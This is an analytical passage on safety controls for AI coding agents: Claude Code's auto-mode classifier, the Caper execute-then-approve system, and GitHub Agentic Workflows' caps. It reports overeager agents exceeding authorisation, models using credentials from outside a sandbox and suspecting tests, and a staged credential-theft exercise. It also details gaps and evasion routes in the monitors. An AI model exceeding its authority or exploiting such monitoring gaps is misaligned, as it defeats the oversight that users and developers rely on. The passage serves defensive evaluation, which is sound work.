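The third tier sends unfamiliar shell commands for review, unlike the stack that Shan and colleagues tested. But in the date-parser example, the second tier lets both the bug fix and the edit to the release settings run without review. The settings edit would not be approved automatically if the file were among Claude Code's protected paths, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the sub-agent then tried to publish a release, the classifier would review that command, but it would have nothing to review if the developer's own release process later used the altered settings.

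### What the classifier receives

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Omitting the explanations prevents Claude from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and omitting the results keeps out any text planted in them. If a README contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier can recognise, without reading the README, that the user never requested the upload.

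The classifier does not see Claude's messages or the tool results, so it cannot check where details came from. If Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether Claude looked up the job's identifier or made it up. When Anthropic tried adding Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at spotting actions that went too far. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

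Because the classifier has the earlier tool calls, it can judge a script by what Claude wrote into it, and it treats a chain of commands as one action. Its instructions include more than 20 rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs, running code from untrusted sources and bypassing review on shared systems. They also require it to read permission narrowly. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

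Each review has up to two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reconsiders the same material with step-by-step reasoning and can overturn the decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so most reviews skip the slower reasoning.

A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool results before Claude receives them. If a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. This is a mild semantic firewall, because the suspect text still reaches the model. To succeed, an attack has to evade the probe or work despite its warning, then redirect Claude into a tool call that the classifier either doesn't check or approves. The probe and the classifier work from different inputs, so their errors should be less likely to coincide than those of the two judges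 in Yang's study. Anthropic gives no separate catch rate for the probe, so outsiders cannot calculate how much protection it adds.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A limit is necessary because agents try other routes after a refusal. If its errors were independent, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions would let through at least one of three attempts 43% of the time. The limit does not serve as a mutation budget, though, because it counts only blocked actions, and an agent could make a thousand permitted edits without reaching it.

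### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. In an "overeager" action, Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
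| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also overturns some correct blocks. The May 2026 statement that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager behaviour restates the 17% miss rate. That rate is based on only 52 cases, about nine of them misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

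Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that weakness directly in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which they describe as the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of server and deployment work. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open exactly which things to change, how far the effects could reach or how risky the action was. Claude Code's runs produced 253 state-changing actions, each of which the researchers checked against a known correct answer. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

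Part of the problem was the second tier, because 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project and never reached the classifier. In tasks that involved cleaning up leftover resources, auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions, because agents that lacked the expected command-line tool edited the files recording the system's state instead. Version control can restore such a file, but it can't undo what a deployment tool did after reading it. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

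Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's because the workloads differ, which seems right. Their 81% rate is for deliberately ambiguous requests and would be a poor estimate for ordinary work. It does suggest that auto mode is a weak defence when a developer gives a vague instruction about shared systems. Anthropic has changed the classifier since their test in April 2026, but project edits could still bypass it in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used for a comparison in October.

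Anthropic's later tests give better results. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the testers' decisions overlapped with auto mode's, which makes it possible to calculate how much each check adds to the other. Auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved, or 88%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or 5%, less than half their refusal rate across all the commands. Adding a human reviewer after the classifier would therefore catch very little more, at least if the reviewer were as inattentive as these testers.

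Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find ones that the classifier missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The revised classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

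The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work people do in each.

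### Resistance to planted instructions

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks switched off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, far too few to estimate the share of otherwise successful attacks that auto mode stops.

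The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, which has its own automated reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result of zero successful attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the newer models or to auto mode. Ten runs of the same scenario are also not independent tests. With the 72 scenarios as the sample, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 4%. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for that year, wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more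 independent confirmation.

The models' own resistance to prompt injection has clearly improved. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and around 5–6% did after 100 adaptive attempts. The July system card for Opus 5 uses a different Gray Swan benchmark and stops at 15 attempts, so its results can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7. On that benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier's (2026) *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* also gives figures for Mythos 5 (2.6%), Sonnet 5 (5.9%), Meta's Muse Spark (16.5%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%).

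On these figures, a developer who moves sub-agents from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 to save money accepts almost three times the risk.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the document. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of those models for overeager behaviour, not injection. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models also said they suspected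 they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real work.

### Harmful instructions from the user

In the injection tests, the harmful instruction is in something the agent reads. In February 2026, before auto mode was public, a researcher at Anthropic instead tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs.

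Anthropic concludes that only controls on the environment could have stopped this. Its model-level defences check whether an action matches what the user wants, and here the user had entered the instruction. The company says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. A network restriction would have blocked the upload regardless of who requested it, and a file boundary would have kept the credentials out of reach.

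An independent measurement, *Ajar* (September 2026), also supports this. *Ajar* made Claude Code propose chosen tool calls and recorded whether auto mode allowed them. When the instruction to make a call was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's messages), auto mode allowed some calls and denied others. When the same instruction was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call it was shown. Better models may not help much either. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

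Anthropic has since added what it calls hard denies. The classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denies target the kind of theft in the February exercise, so "only the environment" may now be slightly too strong. But they still depend on a model recognising the upload for what it is, which a network restriction does not.

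Environmental limits can also fail. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a file with planted instructions led Claude Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The sandbox worked as intended, since its network rules had to allow traffic to that service for the product to work. Anthropic now checks which account such a request belongs to.

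The containment account describes auto mode as one layer "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one", but Anthropic's documentation does not list isolation as a requirement for auto mode and treats a sandbox as an extra. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the starting mode on three plans on August 14, 2026, and was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 12. A developer who keeps the defaults gets the classifier but not the operating-system boundary that could have stopped the February theft.

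### Work that passes to a sub-agent and back

A sub-agent receives its parent's task description in place of a user's message, so a classifier that monitored only the sub-agent would treat everything in that description as authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when the parent delegates a task, while the task can still be compared with the user's request. If the user asked the parent to prepare a release and the parent told a sub-agent to publish it, the classifier could block the sub-agent from starting.

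Before a sub-agent returns its results, the classifier runs a second check on everything the sub-agent did, because even one with a harmless task may have read planted text along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code puts a warning before the results but still delivers them, and any changes remain in place. This may be the first time the classifier reviews the edit to the release settings. Anthropic gives no miss rate for either check.

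Used well, a sub-agent protects its parent by reading untrusted material and returning only structured facts. But Anthropic warns that the parent may trust the report more than it would trust the raw text, because the report comes from its own sub-agent. Suppose the README falsely claims that the project needs a certain release setting. A parent reading the README would see a claim in a file that anyone could have edited, but the same claim in a sub-agent's report looks like the result of an investigation. The check on returning work would probably miss this, since the sub-agent need not have done anything suspicious. Anthropic advises inspecting a tool's output even when the tool is trustworthy, and the same precaution makes sense for sub-agents.

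Steps that a harness approves separately can combine into a leak, as Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported in July 2026.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a parent agent in auto mode overrides a sub-agent's own permission mode, so giving the sub-agent a stricter mode doesn't ensure that a person approves its edits. Developers can still deny it particular tools or actions, because Claude Code enforces deny rules in every mode.

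When a sub-agent runs in the foreground, the user is waiting and can approve or refuse its permission prompts. For background agents with no interface, Claude Code automatically denies any tool call that would need a prompt, according to unofficial documentation of its source code on Mintlify. The same permission settings can therefore let a task succeed in the foreground and fail in the background. Denying these calls is safe, and nobody can approve a dangerous command out of habit, but it may tempt developers to write broader rules in advance so that background work can finish.

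Other harnesses have very different safety controls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses as of July 2026, using a circulated copy for Claude Code. It describes how each system works but does not test its security. It gives Codex as the fullest example of safety controls, with policy rules, a model that reviews approvals and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness of about 100 lines, has only limits on cost and the number of steps. Aider has no sub-agents, so nothing passes between agents to check.

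## Approving a command by its consequences

Auto mode and the OpenClaw stack both judge a shell command without seeing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* gives an example where that fails. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`, which runs instructions stored in the project's Makefile. In one project those instructions delete the build directory, and in another they delete the source code and the repository's history. An approver that reads only the command must give the same answer in both projects, so it will be wrong in one of them.

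A shell command can run code in a script, a build file or a compiled program, and the approver may never have read that code. A risk level assigned from the command's text, whether by pattern matching or by a model, is then a guess about what the code does. File edits mostly avoid this problem because the tool call contains the new text.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52, a filter that judged the command string rather than its effect contributed to the problem. In 31, the approval prompt did not show the user what the command would do. People choose which incidents to publish, so these counts do not measure how often such failures happen.

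### Running the command before approving it

*Shall We Approve?* proposes a system called Caper, which runs each shell command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result. The agent works in a Docker container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. For each command, Caper follows these steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with no network access and a time limit, and records the system calls that the command and its child processes make. It holds back the output from the agent.
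3. It condenses the record into a short effects report.
4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the report and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows it, Caper keeps the changed container, deletes the snapshot and gives the agent the output. If the approver blocks it, Caper discards the changed container and starts a new one from the snapshot. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.

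An allowed command therefore runs only once, and its file changes last only if the approver accepts them.

The effects report is needed because the raw record is long and mostly irrelevant. On one of the two benchmarks, the median record was 62.5 KB and the median report 0.9 KB. The report lists the files the command created, changed or deleted (with the changed lines for small text files), attempted network connections and any output. For output and connections, it also names files the same process had read earlier, so the approver can see, for example, that a script opened a password file before trying to contact a server. Caper reports when a command reads a credential file, even if nothing else follows, and tries to keep the secret values out of the report.

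The approver receives the user's request, the earlier conversation, the command and the report, and judges, without a fixed rule, whether the command's effects fall within what the user asked for. It is also instructed to look for access to credentials, weakened security settings and anything set up to run later. It must not treat the absence of a recorded network connection as proof of safety.

*Shall We Approve?* assumes that the approver, the snapshot and rollback mechanism, and the container boundary all work. The last assumption matters more here than in most approval systems because Caper runs a program before deciding whether to approve it. A text-based approver can refuse a malicious program before it starts, but if a program breaks out of Caper's container, the refusal comes too late. Running the sandbox in a virtual machine, as NVIDIA advises, would reduce that risk.

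### How much harm it prevented

*Shall We Approve?* used two benchmarks. In the first, *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests in realistic projects and judged safety by what the agents did to the workspace. *Shall We Approve?* used the 682 *SABER* tasks that need only shell commands. In 275 of them, the project contains injected instructions. In 174, the danger comes from the agent's own choice of method. In the other 233, the request itself is unsafe because of something in the workspace, such as a sign that a database is in production use.

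The researchers built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent receives a harmless-looking request to run a tool that does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does no damage, so blocking the tool there is always a false positive.

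In the table below, the agent was always GLM-5.3-Flash, and Caper's approver ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. CARE relies mainly on fixed rules, and the next three systems in the table are models that classify risky actions. YoloFS is a file system by Zhong and colleagues that shows the agent its changes and lets it undo them. Each system attempted each task once.

| Approval system | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm done | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
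|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
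| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Compared with no approval, Caper reduced harmful outcomes by about 66% on SABER and 89% on YoloFS-Ext. It blocked the damaging command in 84.3% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, while auto mode did so in 3.9%.

The Claude Code rows for auto mode and Caper give the fairest comparison because they differ only in approval method. The harm rate with Caper was about a third lower than with auto mode on SABER and almost 90% lower on YoloFS-Ext. However, the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna to match Caper's approver, so the auto mode figures do not describe the product that Anthropic ships.

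YoloFS also deserves more credit than its row suggests. Zhong and colleagues designed it to hold changes until the user reviews them and to ask before the agent reads sensitive files. The test scored the files before any user review and blocked nothing, so it measured only whether the agent would notice and undo the damage itself. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66, of which three ended in harm, and undid nothing in 36, of which 33 ended in harm. These results are good evidence for having someone other than the agent judge the effects, but they provide little evidence of how well YoloFS works with an attentive user.

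While checking their own runs, the researchers found false alarms in SABER's original scoring and revised it for every system. Under the original rules, Caper's harm rate was 9.0% and auto mode's was 16.0%, so the ranking does not depend on the revision. The reported rates also exclude tasks that lacked a final verdict for at least one system. The breakdown by type of harm implies that about 580 of the 682 tasks remain.

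### What the added safety costs

Caper blocked the tool in only one of the 102 safe twins, but that count excludes every other command the agent tried. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so it must have blocked a command in at least five safe twins. Some of those blocks may have been justified, since the agent can propose a reckless command even when the tool is harmless.

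The drawback is clearer on SABER, where Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands and the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% to 48.6%. *Shall We Approve?* stresses that safe outcomes held steady, at 66.6% without approval and 67.8% with Caper, but this total includes tasks that the agent declined or stopped to ask the user about. About a quarter of tasks under Caper ended with neither harm nor a safe outcome, up from about 14% without approval. A developer would have to finish those tasks or start them again.

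The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 to a blocked one. With about ten approvals per SABER task, the total delay was roughly 40 seconds, most of it from the approver rather than the snapshots. Model fees were 1.9 cents per task, about three times the cost without approval. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a lighter snapshot method, reports that a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the running time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

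### Observed effects against predicted ones

A simpler design would have a model read the script and predict its effects without running it. The researchers tried this on YoloFS-Ext. An approver that saw only the conversation left harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Adding predicted effects cut harm to 3.9%, lower than Caper's 7.8%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With observed effects, it blocked 1.0% of them. The main benefit of running the command is therefore that the approver refuses far fewer harmless ones. The predictor could not read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one.

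The effects report does not make up for a weak approver. With a weaker model, it reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A developer who runs the approver on a cheap model might see far fewer interruptions and wrongly conclude that it is working well.

A version of Caper whose approver saw only the command and its effects, without the request or the conversation, did better than the full version. Harm was 1.0%, and the approver blocked no safe twins. The damage in YoloFS-Ext is always a lost or overwritten file that the request never mentions, so the approver may not need to know the task there. In real projects it often will, because the user may have wanted a directory deleted.

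All the approval systems worked with the same agent. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested only without approval, caused harm in 52.7% of SABER tasks, compared with 19.7% for GLM-5.3-Flash. In the OpenClaw test, the marginal catch rate varied greatly between models, and nobody has checked whether Caper's also varies.

### Injected instructions and attackers who adapt

In SABER's 275 injection tasks, the user's request is harmless, but source files, configuration or tool output contain malicious instructions, like the planted README in the date-parser example. However, *Shall We Approve?* breaks down its SABER results by type of harm, not by the source of the danger, so the 6.7% cannot be read as an attack success rate for injection. YoloFS-Ext contains no injected instructions, and its hidden damage is closer to that of a compromised software dependency.

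None of the attacks was adaptive, as *Shall We Approve?* acknowledges. An attacker who knew about Caper might write code that behaves differently in a sandbox, spread the damage over several commands, or plant text meant for the approver. Caper seems more exposed to planted text than auto mode, whose classifier never receives tool results. Caper's approver reads shortened tool results and changed lines from files, and relies on an instruction to treat all of it as evidence. The result with the command and effects alone suggests that an approver could sometimes work without the conversation, which would remove one route for planted text.

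### Effects outside the snapshot

Rollback restores the container's files, but it cannot undo sending an email, making a payment or leaking a password to a stranger's server. Caper therefore turns off the network during the trial run, and the report shows the failed connection attempts.

A trial run without network access works for a test suite but is awkward for a command meant to change something elsewhere. If a sub-agent tries to publish a release, the trial can show only that the command tried to connect. After approval, the harness would have to run the command again with network access, and the second run might do something the first did not. *Shall We Approve?* suggests sending the traffic to a recording proxy that returns placeholder answers. The approver would then see what the command tried to send, but not how the real service would have responded.

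Some effects appear only after the command has finished. A command might install a hook that runs at the next commit, or add a program that starts with the machine. The report shows the new file, but the approver has to work out what it will do later. On SABER's persistence tasks, which involve such changes, harm occurred in 20.4% of tasks without approval and 7.4% with Caper. Inside Claude Code, harm occurred in 18.5% of tasks with Caper, slightly more than the 16.7% with auto mode. Each figure comes from about 54 tasks, so the difference between Caper and auto mode is a single task.

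File edits may explain part of that gap, because Caper checks only shell commands. In SABER's own harness the agent has no other tool, but Claude Code also has tools for editing files, and their changes never reach Caper's approver. If an edit plants harmful code, Caper may still catch the damage when a later command runs that code, but it can't catch an edit that is itself the damage, as with the release settings.

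Sub-agents raise a problem that the experiments did not cover, because each run had one agent. If two sub-agents share a container and Caper blocks a command from one, restoring the snapshot would also erase whatever the other had done since the snapshot. Giving each sub-agent its own container would avoid this, but their work would then have to be merged.

### What developers say they approve

Caper leaves people out of the decision, but many developers still approve commands themselves. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The sample was not random. Almost two-thirds of the respondents who gave a country lived in the United States, and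 79% used Claude Code.

The researchers removed most of the 583 submissions. They first excluded 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, then 251 from the social-media group for finishing in under 13 minutes, and finally seven after reading them individually. This strict screening probably removed some honest answers from fast readers, but the main results were in the same direction in both groups.

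The questions covered what people delegate, when they step in, how they review code and how they handle risk. Respondents also reported how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67%). The survey is too small to show whether careful code reviewers are also slightly more careful about actions. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.41 to 1.42, which allows for a substantial difference or none.

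Among respondents who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Respondents described their own habits over the past month or a typical recent one. Their answers are good evidence that the same person can knowingly be careful with code and casual about commands, but we cannot tell from them how many dangerous commands anyone approved or whether closer review would have stopped one. Approving a familiar command without close review can also be sensible, and a single type of action was enough to put someone in the 61%. The survey also did not ask about commands that people had approved in advance.

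People may also overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. Experiments that record behaviour, such as Anthropic's with paid testers, suggest less care. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Those asked about every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task.

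### Showing the effects to a person

Wu and colleagues suggest that previews of an action's effects would lead to better decisions, but they did not test this. They found that respondents who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, including changes to deployment settings. The habit may help, or careful people may just be more likely to have it.

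*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence from an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers. They reviewed requests from an agent doing office work, half of which were unsafe. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details of the action and approved 43.3%. A third saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A fourth saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence stating the combined consequence of the steps, and approved 24.2%.

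Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, since the interval for the adjusted difference includes zero. With the consequence display, the median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and participants approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests (85.8% against 91.7%). Few developers would keep spending that long on each command when a task has ten or more. It makes more sense to show a person the effects of only the few commands that an automated approver cannot decide on, though Caper has no such option.

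In the date-parser example, suppose the README tells agents to run the project's set-up script before the tests, and an outsider has changed the script so that it also rewrites the release settings. A developer who sees only the command sees a request to run a set-up script, which is routine before testing. If the approval prompt also shows the command's effects, the developer sees some new test files and two changed lines in the release settings. The developer can then notice that the second change has nothing to do with dates, without reading the script or the README.

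An automated approver would need to know which task to compare those effects with. The sub-agent's task is to fix a failing test, and a change to the release settings clearly falls outside it. But the developer originally asked for the project to be prepared for release, and the same change could look legitimate when compared with that request. An approver for sub-agents should therefore receive the sub-agent's narrower task as well as the developer's request.

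If the developer misses the change in the approval prompt, it will still appear among the project's changes, where a careful code reviewer could catch it. But a script that reads a password and sends it elsewhere may leave nothing in the code to review, in which case the prompt is the only chance for a person to catch it.

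## Limits on changes for each task and each sub-agent

The approval systems described so far check one command or edit at a time, whereas a mutation budget limits changes across the whole task. The simplest budget is a fixed cap per run. For example, the harness lets an agent open one pull request and blocks a second.

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a deployed product with caps of this kind. It runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs in response to repository events such as a new issue. A maintainer describes the job in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary Actions workflow. Typical jobs include sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub announced general availability on October 28, 2026.

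### How GitHub holds back an agent's changes

These agents run without real-time supervision. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. The agent therefore works in a container with restricted internet access, and its access tokens stay in other containers. It can read the repository's state on GitHub and edit its own copy of the files, but it can change things on GitHub only by adding a request to a buffer.

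Once the agent exits, ordinary software checks whether the workflow's author allowed each type of operation in the buffered requests and whether the number of requests is within the cap. It also removes secrets and unwanted content such as certain links. Separate jobs, which do have write permission, then carry out the requests that pass. GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs".

For code changes, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes the following steps:

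1. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that records the changed lines.
2. A separate job fetches the latest version of the target branch and applies the patch to a new branch.
3. If the patch conflicts with newer changes, the job applies it to the version the agent started from and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve.
4. The job pushes the new branch and opens a pull request. By default this is a draft, and the agent cannot override that setting.

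GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly modify the repository, but the agent can still propose a harmful change. In the date-parser example, it could fix the parser and alter the release settings in its own copy, and both edits would be in the same patch. Because the edits don't reach the repository immediately, later checks can be run on the finished work as a whole. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, edits inside the project take effect immediately.

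### The caps

The table shows some of the default limits. Most come from the November 2026 version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, and the file limit comes from the May version of the pull request documentation.

| Output | Default limit |
|---|---|
| New pull requests | 1 per run |
| Pushes to an existing pull request | 1 per run |
| Files changed in a pull request | 100 |
| Size of a patch | 4,096 KB |
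| New issues | 1 per run |
| Comments | 1 per run |
| Requests to add labels | 5 per run |
| Pull requests closed | 10 per run |
| Other workflows started | 3 per run |
| New Copilot agent sessions | 1 per run |
| Code-scanning alerts | Unlimited |

Maintainers can change these limits. They can also have a workflow read some of them from an input when it starts, so whoever supplies the input sets those limits. If a patch touches too many files, GitHub rejects the whole pull request instead of publishing the first hundred changes. A failed code push cancels the run's remaining outputs of other kinds, such as comments.

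The tight limits on the number of outputs suit one of the dangers GitHub describes, an agent that floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests. The limits on patch size are much looser. At 40 characters a line, 4,096 KB is roughly 100,000 lines, and the documented default was only 1,024 KB in May. A limit that high may stop an agent that has gone badly wrong, but not one that changes a few lines of the release settings.

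All the requests in a run go through the same buffer, so sub-agents inside the run should share its caps. The caps reset with each run, so if a workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, twenty new issues bring twenty sets of caps. A run can also start other workflows that its author has listed. If it starts three and each can open one pull request, a run limited to one pull request can lead to four. GitHub has a separate daily limit on AI credits, but that restricts the cost of running the model, not the changes it makes.

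### Protected files

GitHub also looks at which files a patch touches. As of May 2026, it refused by default any patch that changed:

- lists of software dependencies, such as `package.json`
- instruction files for agents
- the README and other common top-level documents
- the file that determines who must review changes
- anything in `.github` or another top-level directory whose name starts with a dot

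The README is on the list because agents often read it as context. This rule stops a hijacked agent from planting instructions there for the next agent, but it does not stop an agent from following instructions already in the file.

A maintainer can replace the refusal of a patch to a protected file with an issue where a person decides whether to apply the patch, or can lift the protection. The maintainer can also restrict the agent to a list of files, and GitHub then refuses any patch that touches other files. Protected files on that list stay protected unless the maintainer also lifts the protection.

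In the date-parser example, the outcome depends on where the project keeps its release settings. If they are in `.github`, GitHub refuses the whole patch, including the legitimate bug fix. If they are in an ordinary file whose name GitHub doesn't recognise, the patch passes this check. An allowlist with only the date parser and its tests would catch the settings change in either place. However, the maintainer would have to know in advance which files the fix needs, which is hard for a workflow that investigates whatever test fails.

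### The scan and human approval

Before the write jobs start, a language model scans the agent's output and patch. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. It also receives the workflow's description, which helps it tell legitimate changes from suspicious ones. If it detects a threat, or if the scan fails, GitHub publishes nothing.

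By default, the scan is on and uses the same AI engine as the agent. A maintainer can turn it off or add conventional security scanners. Sharing an engine may be a weakness, since the two language model judges in Yang's experiment often missed the same actions. The documentation gives no catch rate or false positive rate for the scan.

Human approval depends on the configuration. A maintainer can require named reviewers to approve the write jobs before they start, or use a staged mode that only previews the changes. Otherwise, the agent's comments and issues appear without anyone's approval. Code changes usually stay in a pull request until someone merges them, although GitHub has an experimental output that merges pull requests automatically once certain policy checks pass. Repository administrators and maintainers can replay the outputs of an earlier run, including one that the scan blocked.

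InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who lets the agent write directly therefore bypasses the staging and the caps.

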